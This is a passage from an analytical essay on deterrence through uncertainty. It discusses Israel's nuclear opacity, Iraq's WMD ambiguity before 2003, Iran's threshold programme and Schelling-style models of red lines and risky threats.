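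Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir met alone on 26 September 1969, and no record of what they agreed has been found. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later documents that Meir promised not to test nuclear weapons, declare them or make them visible, and that Nixon in return stopped pressing Israel. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The White House also ended the annual American visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, and in June a diplomat was still trying to arrange the next one. American diplomats asked to see the notes of the September meeting without success, and Kissinger wrote "have never seen" on one of the requests.

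By 1975 American intelligence was convinced that Israel had nuclear weapons. When a congressman asked the State Department what it knew, officials there wanted to give a much vaguer answer than the CIA would have, partly because a frank answer, if it leaked, "would have the effect of fact". Like Kissinger, they thought an official American statement could do damage that widespread belief in the arsenal had not.

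Israel may have broken the promise not to test, though without making its weapons officially visible. In September 1979 an American satellite over the South Atlantic recorded a signal typical of a nuclear explosion. A scientific panel appointed by the White House concluded that the signal probably didn't come from one. Other researchers, inside and outside the American government, have since argued that it did, and most of those outside suspect Israel.

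### After Vanunu

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, gave the Sunday Times of London a detailed account of the programme, with photographs of weapon components. Israeli agents abducted him, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The government did not change its formula, and the policy has lasted another forty years. Its survival after the disclosure is good evidence that it depends on withholding acknowledgement, not on hiding the facts.

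Israeli politicians have also let slip that Israel has nuclear weapons. A letter that 30 House Democrats sent to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 4 May 2026 lists several cases (Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro, 2026). According to the letter, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert named Israel in a list of nuclear powers on German television in 2006. In November 2023 Amichai Eliyahu, the heritage minister, said that dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza was "one of the possibilities". Some hints are more deliberate. CNN reports that in a July 2026 speech Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu mentioned a "textile factory" meeting with the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission.

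Such remarks probably do less damage than a formal declaration. A foreign government that wants to avoid a confrontation can treat them as blunders or jokes. But the remarks get harder to ignore as they accumulate, especially when the speaker is the prime minister.

### Whether the weapons deterred attacks

Israel had a nuclear device by 1967, according to the National Security Archive, but this did not deter Egypt and Syria from attacking in 1973. Defenders of Israel's policy of opacity argue that it limited the war. The Egyptian and Syrian armies fought mainly for the Sinai Peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967, and did not try to overrun Israel itself. The Israeli strategist Yehezkel Dror argued in 1989 that Israel's nuclear capabilities had forced Egypt and Syria to limit their aims.

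Egypt also had an ordinary military reason to stop near the Suez Canal, since farther east its troops would have lost the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles. Yair Evron, another Israeli scholar, concluded in the 1980s that conventional deterrence had worked for Israel and nuclear deterrence had not. According to some accounts, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan urged the cabinet early in the war to prepare for nuclear use or at least signal that Israel was capable of it. If so, even one of Israel's leaders doubted that silent deterrence was enough.

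In 1991 Iraq fired about forty Scud missiles at Israel. Iraq had chemical weapons but used conventional warheads. It may have done so for fear of an Israeli nuclear response, but the United States had also threatened Iraq with severe retaliation if it used chemical weapons, so it is hard to say which threat mattered.

Iran has attacked Israel directly several times since April 2024, most heavily during the war that the United States and Israel launched against it on 28 February 2026. A photograph in The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) shows a kindergarten in the town of Dimona damaged by an Iranian missile. According to the Democrats' letter, Iranian missiles have also targeted the nuclear site itself. Israel's weapons therefore failed to deter attacks even on the place most closely associated with them.

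Even a very small chance of Israeli nuclear retaliation should outweigh what Iran could gain from a missile raid. Since Iran attacked repeatedly, it must have thought a nuclear response extremely unlikely, or expected to lose a great deal by holding back. Both are plausible, because a nuclear strike would be far out of proportion to a raid that damaged a kindergarten, and a government already at war may see little benefit in restraint.

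Acknowledgement probably would not have stopped these attacks. According to the letter, Iranian strikes in the same war targeted British bases in Cyprus, although Britain acknowledges its nuclear weapons. Israel's weapons may still deter attempts to destroy the country, but since Egypt made peace in 1979, no enemy on Israel's borders has been strong enough to make a serious attempt, so the claim has barely been tested.

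### Whether the region stayed unarmed

The INSS analysts argue that because Israel did not talk about its weapons or threaten anyone with them, most of its neighbours could "grudgingly" live with them and did not seek their own. Egypt fits this account best. It has campaigned for years for Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and threatened to obstruct the treaty's extension in 1995. Yet it made peace with Israel without first insisting that Israel join, and it never built a bomb. The peace and the American aid that came with it also gave Egypt good reasons not to build one.

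The argument that Israel's silence discouraged other states in the region from seeking nuclear weapons fits Iraq, Libya and Syria less well, because each started a secret nuclear programme while Israel was keeping quiet. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, so force is part of the reason no other state in the region has nuclear weapons. Force also helps Israel stay silent, which would be harder if an enemy had nuclear weapons. Netanyahu reportedly said in 2001 that Israel would have to end the policy if Iran acquired them.

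Governments can also respond to weapons that nobody has acknowledged. Robert Gates, about to become American defence secretary, told the Senate in 2006 that Iran was "surrounded by powers with nuclear weapons", and included Israel among them. Saudi Arabia, however, has lived near Israel's arsenal for decades without announcing that it would have to match it, whereas its crown prince said in 2023 that if Iran got a nuclear weapon, "we will have to get one". Israel's silence may have made that restraint easier, but the Saudis also have more to fear from Iran than from Israel.

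In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Whether the agreement covers those weapons is unclear, and Iran is at least as likely a reason for it as Israel. Kissinger feared that publicity about Israel's arsenal would lead Arab states to find a nuclear protector. Saudi Arabia may now have found one, although Israel has not announced its arsenal.

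Israel's silence probably eased the pressure on Egypt's leaders, but there is little evidence that it did much to hold back governments that really wanted a bomb. Still, Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an announcement could push other countries in the region to follow suit. Israel can announce its weapons at any time but can never retract the announcement, which is a reason to wait if the effects are uncertain.

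### What the silence costs

American legislators have had to discuss the Middle East's nuclear balance without official confirmation that Israel has nuclear weapons. In 2008 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published a 61-page report on avoiding a nuclear arms race in the region, with chapters on Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2014), the report dealt with Israel's weapons in a footnote, which took no position on whether they existed and said that the "perception" mattered more to Israel's neighbours than the reality.

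The war with Iran, fought jointly with Israel, has given the American legislators who oversee it good reason to ask about Israel's nuclear weapons. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, asked about them at a hearing in March 2026, but Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said he could not answer. Castro then organised a letter to ask whether Israel has told American officials of any acts that would trigger nuclear use, whether it has promised not to use nuclear weapons, and what would happen to Americans in the region if a strike on Dimona released radiation.

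Washington could answer most of them in secret. At a hearing on 3 June, Rubio said the State Department might be able to discuss the subject in a closed session, according to Jewish Insider's *Rubio defends Israeli operations in Lebanon, despite Trump-Netanyahu spat* (2026). Such a briefing would help Congress supervise the war without officially acknowledging the arsenal in public, though American voters would learn nothing from it.

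In the 1960s, the philosopher Yeshayahu Leibowitz complained that Israel's military censor was protecting the government from its own people. In INSS's *The Routinization of Nuclear Ambiguity*, Adam Raz argues that secrecy has spread far beyond the facts it was meant to cover, and that this harms Israeli democracy. He separates factual questions, such as what weapons Israel has, from questions about what it ought to do, and thinks Israelis could discuss many of the second kind without endangering the policy of ambiguity. If so, some of the harm comes from officials' habits, and the government could reduce it without acknowledging its arsenal.

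The letter also objects to a double standard, since the United States talks openly about the nuclear weapons of Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, China and North Korea. In 2013, the INSS analysts answered a related complaint, that Israel and Iran should face the same demands. They wrote that Iran signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted its benefits and then cheated, while Israel never signed. They added that Israel could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, so calls for it to sign amount to calls for it to disarm. That is a fair reply to that complaint, but the Democrats are asking Washington to speak candidly, which would not require Israel to sign or give up anything.

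Silence also spares Washington some legal trouble. DeCamp (2026), in *'Most of the World Assesses' That Israel Has Nuclear Weapons*, points to the Symington Amendment of 1976, which bars American aid to countries that trade in uranium enrichment technology outside international safeguards. The amendment may not cover Israel, whose programme is older than the law and is thought to rely mainly on plutonium. The Democrats offer to deal with any such problem through legislation, as Congress did for India. This benefit may be shrinking. In November 2026 President Trump said the United States might end its nearly $4 billion in military aid to Israel at the end of the year, which would make a ban on aid matter less. CNN notes, however, that acknowledgement could also lead to economic sanctions or an arms embargo.

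### The argument over disclosure

The political scientist Louis René Beres wants Israel to say more about its arsenal to strengthen deterrence. *How Israel's Shift from 'Deliberate Ambiguity' to 'Selective Disclosure' Could Prevent a Catastrophic War* (Beres, 2026) calls for an "incremental but defined end" to its policy of ambiguity. Admitting that the weapons exist would achieve little, since Israel's enemies already believe they do. Beres explains in The Jerusalem Post that the purpose would be to convince them that the weapons are "usable at all levels of military engagement". Israel might, for example, describe in general terms how its weapons would survive a first strike, or what kinds of attack they are meant to answer.

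Beres has identified a real weakness. Iran's attacks suggest that it thought Israel very unlikely to answer a missile raid with nuclear weapons, and a slightly higher estimate might have deterred it. But Israel would have to persuade Iran that it might use nuclear weapons against attacks that come nowhere near threatening Israel's survival. If Iran attacked anyway and Israel didn't use them, Iran might also begin to doubt Israel's most important threat, which is to retaliate if its existence is in danger.

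Beres (2026) warns in *After the Iran War* that even a favourable outcome to the wars with Iran could leave Israel facing another dangerous enemy, perhaps Egypt, Turkey or Saudi Arabia. Yet an Israeli announcement of its arsenal might push these same countries towards a bomb. If INSS is right that Israel's silence helps them to stay without nuclear weapons, disclosure could create the danger that Beres wants it to deter.

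An Israeli government may soon have to consider the question formally, because a new law requires any new government to prepare a written national security strategy within 150 days of taking office. In *Creating Israel's National Security Strategy*, Beres (2026) wants the planners to consider more explicit uses of nuclear deterrence, but expects the nuclear part to stay highly classified. The law could therefore produce a thorough review that the public never hears about.

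Cohen's objection has more to do with democracy. *The Worst-Kept Secret* credits the policy with making nuclear weapons less prominent in the region but argues that it has become an anachronism. In Cohen's view, the policy keeps citizens from knowing about their state's most dangerous weapons and from holding anyone responsible for them. It also fits badly with international expectations that nuclear states will be open about their arsenals. This argument doesn't depend on whether disclosure would deter Iran, so someone could accept it and still think the INSS analysts are right about the region.

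In 2026, part of the American side began to question the bargain. In *The Iran War Is Eroding Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity* (2026), the Israeli foreign policy analyst Yonatan Touval reports that Cohen called the Democrats' letter a break with a taboo half a century old. Touval writes that until the Iran war, attention had stayed on what Iran was building and away from what Israel already had. The letter is cautiously worded. It says that the public record "strongly and consistently" supports the conclusion that Israel has nuclear weapons, but also calls the programme "potential" and says that Israel "may possess" them.

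The State Department replied, "We refer you to the Government of Israel for your questions about Israel's capabilities," according to *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*, from the office of Rep. Joaquin Castro. At the June hearing Rubio went further, telling Castro that "most of the world assesses that they do" have nuclear weapons. CNN called this perhaps the frankest public assessment any American diplomat had given. But Rubio was describing what others believe, and he added that Israel had never acknowledged the weapons and that not discussing them was "a feature of our foreign policy".

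That is still the policy in both countries. In November the State Department told CNN that it does not comment publicly on "specific platforms and postures", and the Israeli prime minister's office did not respond. Later that month, the Jerusalem Post reported that Israel still officially maintained it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East.

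## Iraq and Iran, where doubt did not protect

Iraq's rivals, unlike Israel's, were wrong about its weapons. In early 2003 most governments, including many that did not want a war, suspected that Saddam Hussein had chemical or biological weapons or was working on them. The United States and its allies invaded that March. The Iraq Survey Group, which the Americans sent to search the country, found no militarily significant stocks. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its weapons in 1991.

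Saddam lost power partly because he was suspected of having weapons he no longer had. This was deterrence by doubt only if he wanted his enemies to keep suspecting him, and not if he wanted to clear himself but couldn't.

### The evidence that Saddam was bluffing

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and its longer-range missiles under inspection, and made relief from sanctions depend on it. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 Duelfer report, describes Saddam as torn between disarming to end the sanctions and seeming armed to deter his enemies. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and that fear of them had kept the American-led coalition from going on to Baghdad in 1991.

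Iran remained Saddam Hussein's main enemy. According to the Duelfer report, he thought the UN's failure to reach a firm conclusion about his weapons made Iran hesitate. He compared the inspections to a blow on the wrist that disables a strong arm, because they would show Iran where Iraq was weak. In 2004 he told the FBI that the Iranian threat was the main reason he had not let the inspectors back in, according to UPI's *Saddam says Iran threat to Iraq, docs say* (2009).

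The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a study for the American military, reached a similar view. It drew on interviews with dozens of captured leaders and on hundreds of thousands of Iraqi documents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Baliga and Sjöström quote Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who wrote the study, on Saddam telling his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons. He "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. In *Saddam's Delusions*, a 2006 Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Woods called the doubt a requirement in the region but "a real detriment in an international arena".

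Much of this evidence comes from prisoners. The Duelfer report warns that many feared prosecution and avoided sensitive subjects, and Saddam may have preferred to look cunning rather than trapped. His cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. Between 1998 and 2003, Iraqi leaders also saw Iran as a long-term danger rather than an imminent one, which makes it harder to see why Saddam would have risked so much to keep Iran uncertain.

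There is also little sign that doubt about Iraq's weapons deterred Iran. In April 2001 Iran fired more than 60 missiles at a base of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group that Saddam sheltered. Iran did not invade, but Iraqi commanders thought it was in no condition to do so anyway.

### The evidence that Iraq could not clear itself

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers a different explanation. Iraq had cheated early on, so every later admission exposed its earlier lies and made it less likely that sanctions would be lifted. But continued denial also kept the sanctions in place.

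*Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023), a lecture based on Iraqi and UN records, describes how Iraqi scientists recommended in the spring of 1991 that Iraq tell the inspectors everything. Saddam's powerful son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, instead decided to declare only what outsiders already knew. Inspectors soon photographed a convoy of trucks carrying equipment that had no use except in a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq denied having one, then admitted it a few days later.

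Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that it had not declared. Officials feared an attack if they admitted to these as well, so Iraq burned, blew up or buried them without telling the UN. The inspectors tried to account for every warhead but could never confirm how many Iraq had destroyed. When Iraq later said truthfully that the weapons were gone, it had little evidence to prove it.

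Later admissions also backfired. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk but denied ever putting them into weapons. Nobody believed this. The statement was a compromise between officials who wanted to confess and others, including Kamel, who feared that a full confession would reopen every earlier declaration. Kamel defected to Jordan the next month. Not knowing what he would reveal, Iraq put boxes of previously hidden documents on his chicken farm and tipped off the inspectors. Sceptical governments took the boxes as proof that Iraq was always hiding something.

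Saddam could not fully control his own officials. Braut-Hegghammer describes ministers spending hours pleading with their staff to cooperate with the inspectors, and employees hiding documents in their gardens, some hoping to profit from them.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), builds on this account but puts more of the blame on Washington. A government has little reason to confess if it expects the same punishment either way. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and the inspectors left in December 1998.

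### What the records favour

The two explanations predict nearly opposite behaviour. A leader who wants to seem armed has no reason to hide how many weapons he once made, but would resist any proof that they are gone. One who fears punishment for past cheating would instead play down what he once had and insist that nothing is left.

Iraq mostly concealed its weapons programmes. It denied its nuclear programme in 1991 and hid its biological weapons for four years, and weapons that Iran did not suspect could hardly have deterred it. Iraq tended to make admissions when it thought outsiders already knew the facts, as after Kamel's defection. In private, Saddam tried to convince people that Iraq had disarmed. Shortly before the American air strikes of December 1998, he told colleagues who he feared might still have doubts, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Pauly, who used recordings of such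 meetings, found no new evidence that Saddam pretended to have weapons in order to deter Iran or Israel.

In early 2002 Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. According to Braut-Hegghammer, they objected that this would expose former suppliers, break non-proliferation rules and reveal details of Iraq's missiles. Only the last objection concerned Iraq's security, and it was not a main one.

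The bluffing theory is also older than the captured records. Braut-Hegghammer found that UN inspectors had suggested it to Washington and London in 1992, and that some people who held it then were also involved in the postwar investigation. The later finding is therefore not fully independent of the earlier guess.

Iraq obstructed some inspections because Saddam believed that inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers, according to a former official cited in the Duelfer report. The official said Saddam had inspectors kept out of a party headquarters in 1998 for this reason, not because he had weapons there.

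The best evidence for bluffing may be how Saddam treated his own generals. Until December 2002 he let them think he had "something in his hand". When he told them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, they were surprised and morale dropped quickly. He evidently saw some value in doubt, at least inside Iraq.

On balance, the records support Braut-Hegghammer's account as the main explanation for Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s. Fear of Iran probably made Saddam less eager to resolve the doubt about his weapons, but there is little sign of that fear in the documents from the time. If this reading is right, Iraq is a weaker example of deterrence by doubt than its reputation suggests. It also exposes a gap in the models of hidden weapons. They assume that a state can end the doubt at any time by admitting inspectors, but Iraq had destroyed the evidence along with the weapons.

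### One doubt and two audiences

Whatever Saddam intended, Iran and the United States both suspected that Iraq was armed. Suppose Iran would gain 20 by attacking an unarmed Iraq and lose 60 by attacking an armed one. By the usual formula, it holds back if it thinks the chance that Iraq is armed is above 20/80, or 25%. Suppose the United States would lose 100 by leaving an armed Iraq alone and 30 by fighting a war to disarm it. It attacks if it thinks the chance is above 30/100, or 30%.

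Saddam is then safe from both countries only if they put the chance that Iraq is armed between 25% and 30%. If the United States becomes twice as afraid of an armed Iraq, its limit falls to 15%, and no shared estimate deters both countries. A patron restraining two rivals can face the same problem, but here the state facing it is itself under threat. Iraq might try to tell the two countries different things, but Iran can also read the inspectors' reports.

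The terrorist attacks of September 2001 probably had this effect on American fears. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, which American leaders thought would shift the balance of power quickly and heavily in Iraq's favour.

Saddam did not see how much had changed. Captured generals, asked by Woods and his colleagues to rank the threats to Iraq, put internal enemies first, then the neighbours, then an outside coalition. The defence minister explained that a man with a knife at his belly worries less about a rifle over the hill. Saddam had lost control of all but one province during the uprisings of 1991, so he had reason to fear internal enemies. But he also thought the United States already had what it wanted in the Gulf and would not accept the casualties of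 an invasion.

By late 2002 Saddam Hussein was trying to reassure Washington. He readmitted the inspectors in November and told officials in December to cooperate completely. The inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the war. But after a decade of deception, even honest orders looked suspicious. Lacey describes an Iraqi telling a site by radio to make sure the inspectors found no banned weapons, which sounded to American listeners like an order to hide them. Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* describes the same misunderstanding over orders to remove all traces of past programmes.

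American certainty made some Iraqis doubt their own government. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of military industry, knew a great deal about Iraq's programmes, but he began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something because he could not understand why President Bush would make such threats without solid information.

Better proof that Iraq had disarmed might not have saved Saddam. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into those who think Washington acted mainly out of fear of Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and those who think it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, doubt about Iraq's weapons was more a justification for the war than a reason for it. Pauly quotes Bush as saying privately in March 2003 that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. Pauly also admits that his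 theory cannot explain why Saddam readmitted the inspectors if he expected to be punished whatever he did.

### Why honest states also hide their strength

Iraq had past cheating to hide, but governments with no cheating to hide also spend heavily on military secrecy. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, explain why this can be rational. In their models, two states start with no secrets from each other. Each decides how much to arm, and then they bargain. If they fail to agree, they fight, and the outcome depends on what each has built. In a large class of these models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its arms, even though this creates a risk of war.

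For example, suppose two states dispute $100, arming costs $10, and a war costs each side $20. Equal forces have an even chance of winning, while an armed state beats an unarmed one 90% of the time. Neither state can see whether the other has armed.

If each expects the other to stay unarmed, they can split the money and take $50 each. But one of them could arm in secret, refuse the split and fight. That is worth $60 on average (90 − 20 − 10), so mutual disarmament does not last.

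If each state expects the other to arm, an even split gives each $50, or $40 after paying for its weapons. But one could secretly skip the weapons, accept the same split and keep the full $50, because its rival can't tell the difference. The same saving would tempt a state that everyone expected to be the only armed one.

No predictable choice is stable, so each state has to arm some of the time and leave its rival unsure whether it is armed. An armed state may then refuse an even split because it hopes its rival is unarmed. Sometimes the rival is also armed and refuses, and they fight a war that both would have avoided if each had known the other was armed.

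Fearon traced many wars to private information, and this argument explains where some of that information comes from. The argument depends on arming being hard to observe. If each state could see the other's forces, neither could surprise its rival or win concessions with weapons it didn't have. But a state that reveals its forces alone gives away its own secrets without learning its rival's, so it is hard to end secrecy one country at a time.

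### Iran on the threshold

Governments worried less about whether Iran already had nuclear weapons than about how soon it could build one. A threshold state has the materials and skills to make a nuclear weapon quickly but has not made one. In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is already done at 60%. The stock was enough for about nine bombs by the agency's standard, if Iran enriched it further.

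Iran had also reduced the inspectors' access in 2021 and removed monitoring cameras in 2022. As a result, the IAEA no longer knew how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had built. American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, while Israel said it had begun taking steps towards one. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

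Threshold status may have given Iran some leverage before then, but it could not provide nuclear retaliation. It also gave Iran's enemies a reason to attack before Iran had a bomb. Baliga and Sjöström's warning about states halfway to a weapon fits Iran well. Attacking had also become less dangerous because in 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences.

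The strikes destroyed equipment but increased uncertainty. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the sites. The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated in an early assessment that they had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could then no longer verify what had happened to the uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60% when the attack began. For a government inclined to attack again, the missing uranium was a reason to act before Iran could use it, though a more cautious government could argue that bombing is a poor way to deal with material nobody can find.

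War followed in February 2026, so doubt about the missing uranium had failed to prevent it. This sequence does not prove that the missing uranium caused the war, because both governments also objected to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups.

The United States also had fewer experts who could have judged the evidence. The Middle East Policy Council's *Forgetting the Iraq War Lessons?* compares the Iran war with the invasion of Iraq and notes that the State Department had merged its Iran office with its Iraq office and cut at least 80 experts from the bureau for the region. A state that relies on doubt to deter an enemy needs that enemy to weigh the doubt carefully, but cannot control whether it does.

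### When suspicion deters and when it provokes

The example of the two audiences assumed that a war would cost the United States 30 whether or not Iraq was armed. Normally, hidden weapons deter because they would make a war more costly. Let r be the chance that the target is armed, W the harm from leaving an armed target alone, and C the basic cost of a war. Let D be the extra damage the weapons would do if the target could use them, and s the chance that a first strike would destroy them. If the attack removes the threat, a state that wants only to disarm its rival does better to attack when

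r × W > C + r × (1 − s) × D

This example keeps W at 100 and C at 30, and sets D at 80. If a first strike has no chance of destroying the weapons, the attacker holds back even when it is certain they exist, because waiting means a loss of 100 and war a loss of 110. If the attacker is 90% confident of destroying them, the weapons add only 8 to the expected loss from attacking an armed target, and it attacks once r is above about 33%. If its fear of waiting also doubles, raising W to 200, that threshold falls to about 16%.

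More suspicion makes an attack more attractive when W is larger than (1 − s) × D, and less attractive when W is smaller. Doubt therefore protects a state best when its weapons would do great harm, when an attacker can't count on destroying them first, and when the attacker can tolerate leaving them alone. Israel's enemies have faced roughly these conditions for decades. In 2025 Iran had no finished nuclear weapon, so its programme added to W but added almost nothing to D.

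In 2003 the United States feared waiting and, Debs and Monteiro argue, expected fairly small losses from a war. Its losses far exceeded what its leaders had foreseen, but only the losses they expected could have deterred them from invading.

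## Threats with unclear red lines

An attacker may know that a state is armed and willing to fight but not know what would make it fight. Many challenges come in degrees, such as moving troops forward one kilometre or a hundred, and a rival has to decide how much to tolerate. A red line is the act that a state says will trigger a response. Guzansky (2013), in *Thin Red Lines*, compares it to a tripwire, with which a state defines a prohibited act and the retaliation to expect. The state can leave either the act or the retaliation vague.

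### Clear lines and blurred ones

When a red line is clear, an opponent knows how far it can safely go. Suppose an opponent can advance to any point on a scale from 0 to 10, and gains x by going to point x. If it crosses the defender's line, it keeps what it has taken, but the defender's response reduces its payoff by C.

With a clear line at 5 and C = 20, the opponent stops at 5. It gains 5 there, while going all the way would leave it with 10 − 20, or −10. Now suppose it knows only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Going to x then crosses the line with probability x/10, and is worth on average

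x − (x/10) × C

With C = 20 this comes to −x, so any advance leaves the opponent worse off and it does not start. With C = 8 it comes to 0.2x, so the opponent advances all the way to 10, where it is certain to have crossed the line but still comes out 2 ahead. A clear line at 5 would have stopped it there, because stopping is worth 5 and going on to 10 is worth only 2. In this case blurring the line hurts both sides. The opponent ends up with 2 instead of 5, and the defender loses everything in dispute and also has to carry out its threat.

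| Cost of the response (C) | Opponent stops at, with a clear line at 5 | Opponent stops at, with a blurred line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 |

The clear line holds when C is above 5, but the blurred line holds only when C is above 10. Blurring therefore helps when punishment is heavy and can hurt when it is light.

Even a heavy punishment deters small steps only if the opponent thinks a small step might trigger it. If the opponent is sure that nothing below 5 will cause a response, it takes 5 without risk, however unclear the line is after that. If everyone believed the defender would punish the first step, a clear line at 0 would also work whenever C is above 10. Blurring the line is most useful to a defender who can't convincingly threaten to fight over a small step but can leave the opponent unsure whether it would.

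A light punishment also fails to deter an opponent that assumes the worst about where the line is. That opponent will act as if the line were at 0, and if it expects to lose 8 for any step at all, it may as well go to 10.

The result changes if the opponent has to advance gradually and a response would halt it where it stands. Suppose C is 8 and the opponent has reached 2 without a response. The line must lie somewhere in the remaining 8 units, so a small further step of length d has a d/8 chance of bringing a punishment of 8. The expected loss is d, which equals the gain. Beyond 2, each step loses more than it gains on average, so the opponent stops there, whereas a clear line at 5 would have let it advance to 5. A blurred line with a light punishment is therefore most likely to fail against an opponent that can seize everything at once.

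This assumes that the opponent is sure there is a line. If each unpunished step persuades the opponent that the defender will never respond, it will keep going. *Salami Tactics* (2021) examines rivals who repeatedly make small gains and present each as a fait accompli. Using a formal model, it finds that this approach is most attractive when, among other things, retaliation would be damaging.

In August 2012, President Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moved or used in Syria would cross a red line. Reports of small chemical attacks followed, and it was hard to say whether any of them crossed that line. A year later, a chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Obama prepared air strikes but then accepted a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons.

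One remedy is to threaten to punish each step towards the forbidden act. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) suggests deterring a man from kicking a dog by threatening a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. Being near the dog does no harm, but everyone can see it, and a small punishment is easier to believe than a large one. Schelling also recommends attaching threats to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. This is harder when the early steps are hidden or have innocent uses, as may be the case in AI development.

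Rivals may also learn each other's red lines only by approaching them. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) report some indication that international crises are most volatile in their early stages, because often neither side yet understands the other's red lines.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling generally opposed vague limits. A defender that says only that it may act also admits that it may not. If the defender hasn't defined its line carefully, the opponent will realise that when the time comes, both of them will want to avoid a punishment that hurts them both. The defender will then find a reason to decide that nobody has crossed the line.

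But Schelling allowed an exception for threats whose outcome the threatener doesn't fully control. Suppose two people are in a rowing boat and one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The other won't believe it. If the first person starts rocking the boat, the threat becomes more convincing, because the boat may tip over even though neither of them wants it to. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In a crisis between nuclear powers, a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre could start a war that neither government would choose.

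An opponent who is unsure what a defender will decide can study the defender's interests and predict its choice. If the danger is an accident, knowing that the defender wants peace is only partly reassuring. When a defender has a clear choice and does nothing about a challenge, the opponent learns something about its resolve. The opponent learns much less from surviving a risk of accidental war, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

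Schelling's mathematics shows why a threatener might even prefer a chance of punishment to a certain one. Suppose the opponent gains 1 by defying a threat unpunished and loses 9 if punished. By the usual formula, a chance of punishment just above 1/10 is enough to deter it. Suppose too that the threatener gains 1 if the threat works and loses 20 if it has to punish, and that there is a 10% chance the threat will fail whatever its size, perhaps because the message never arrives. A threat of certain punishment is worth

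0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

and is not worth making. A threat of a 10% chance of punishment is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.7

The two threats deter the opponent equally often, but the smaller one does much less damage when it fails. Schelling therefore advises making the risk no larger than deterrence requires.

The threatener has to run a real risk. Schelling points out that a government can't simply announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that makes the situation harder to control, and the danger builds while the contest lasts. A 1% weekly risk of disaster adds up to nearly 10% over ten weeks and about 41% over a year.

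Pauly and McDermott object in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that somebody still has to order a nuclear attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither event led automatically to war, because Kennedy and Khrushchev could still choose how to respond. Pauly and McDermott attribute much of the risk to leaders, who may react to an accident or a humiliation with anger or fear. This makes Schelling's distinction less sharp, because the final step may be a decision that even the person making it could not have predicted.

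Shared risk can also restrain the defender. In Schram's model, a greater danger of accidental nuclear war makes fighting less attractive to both sides, so deterrence can fail more often. It also gives states a reason to finish a war quickly, before an accident happens. Schram suggests that this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively. Seibt thinks the danger of uncontrolled escalation might deter China over Taiwan, but notes that some analysts argue a risk-tolerant Beijing could threaten to escalate deliberately, for example by striking the American homeland, to make Washington back down.

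### Uncertain punishment in law

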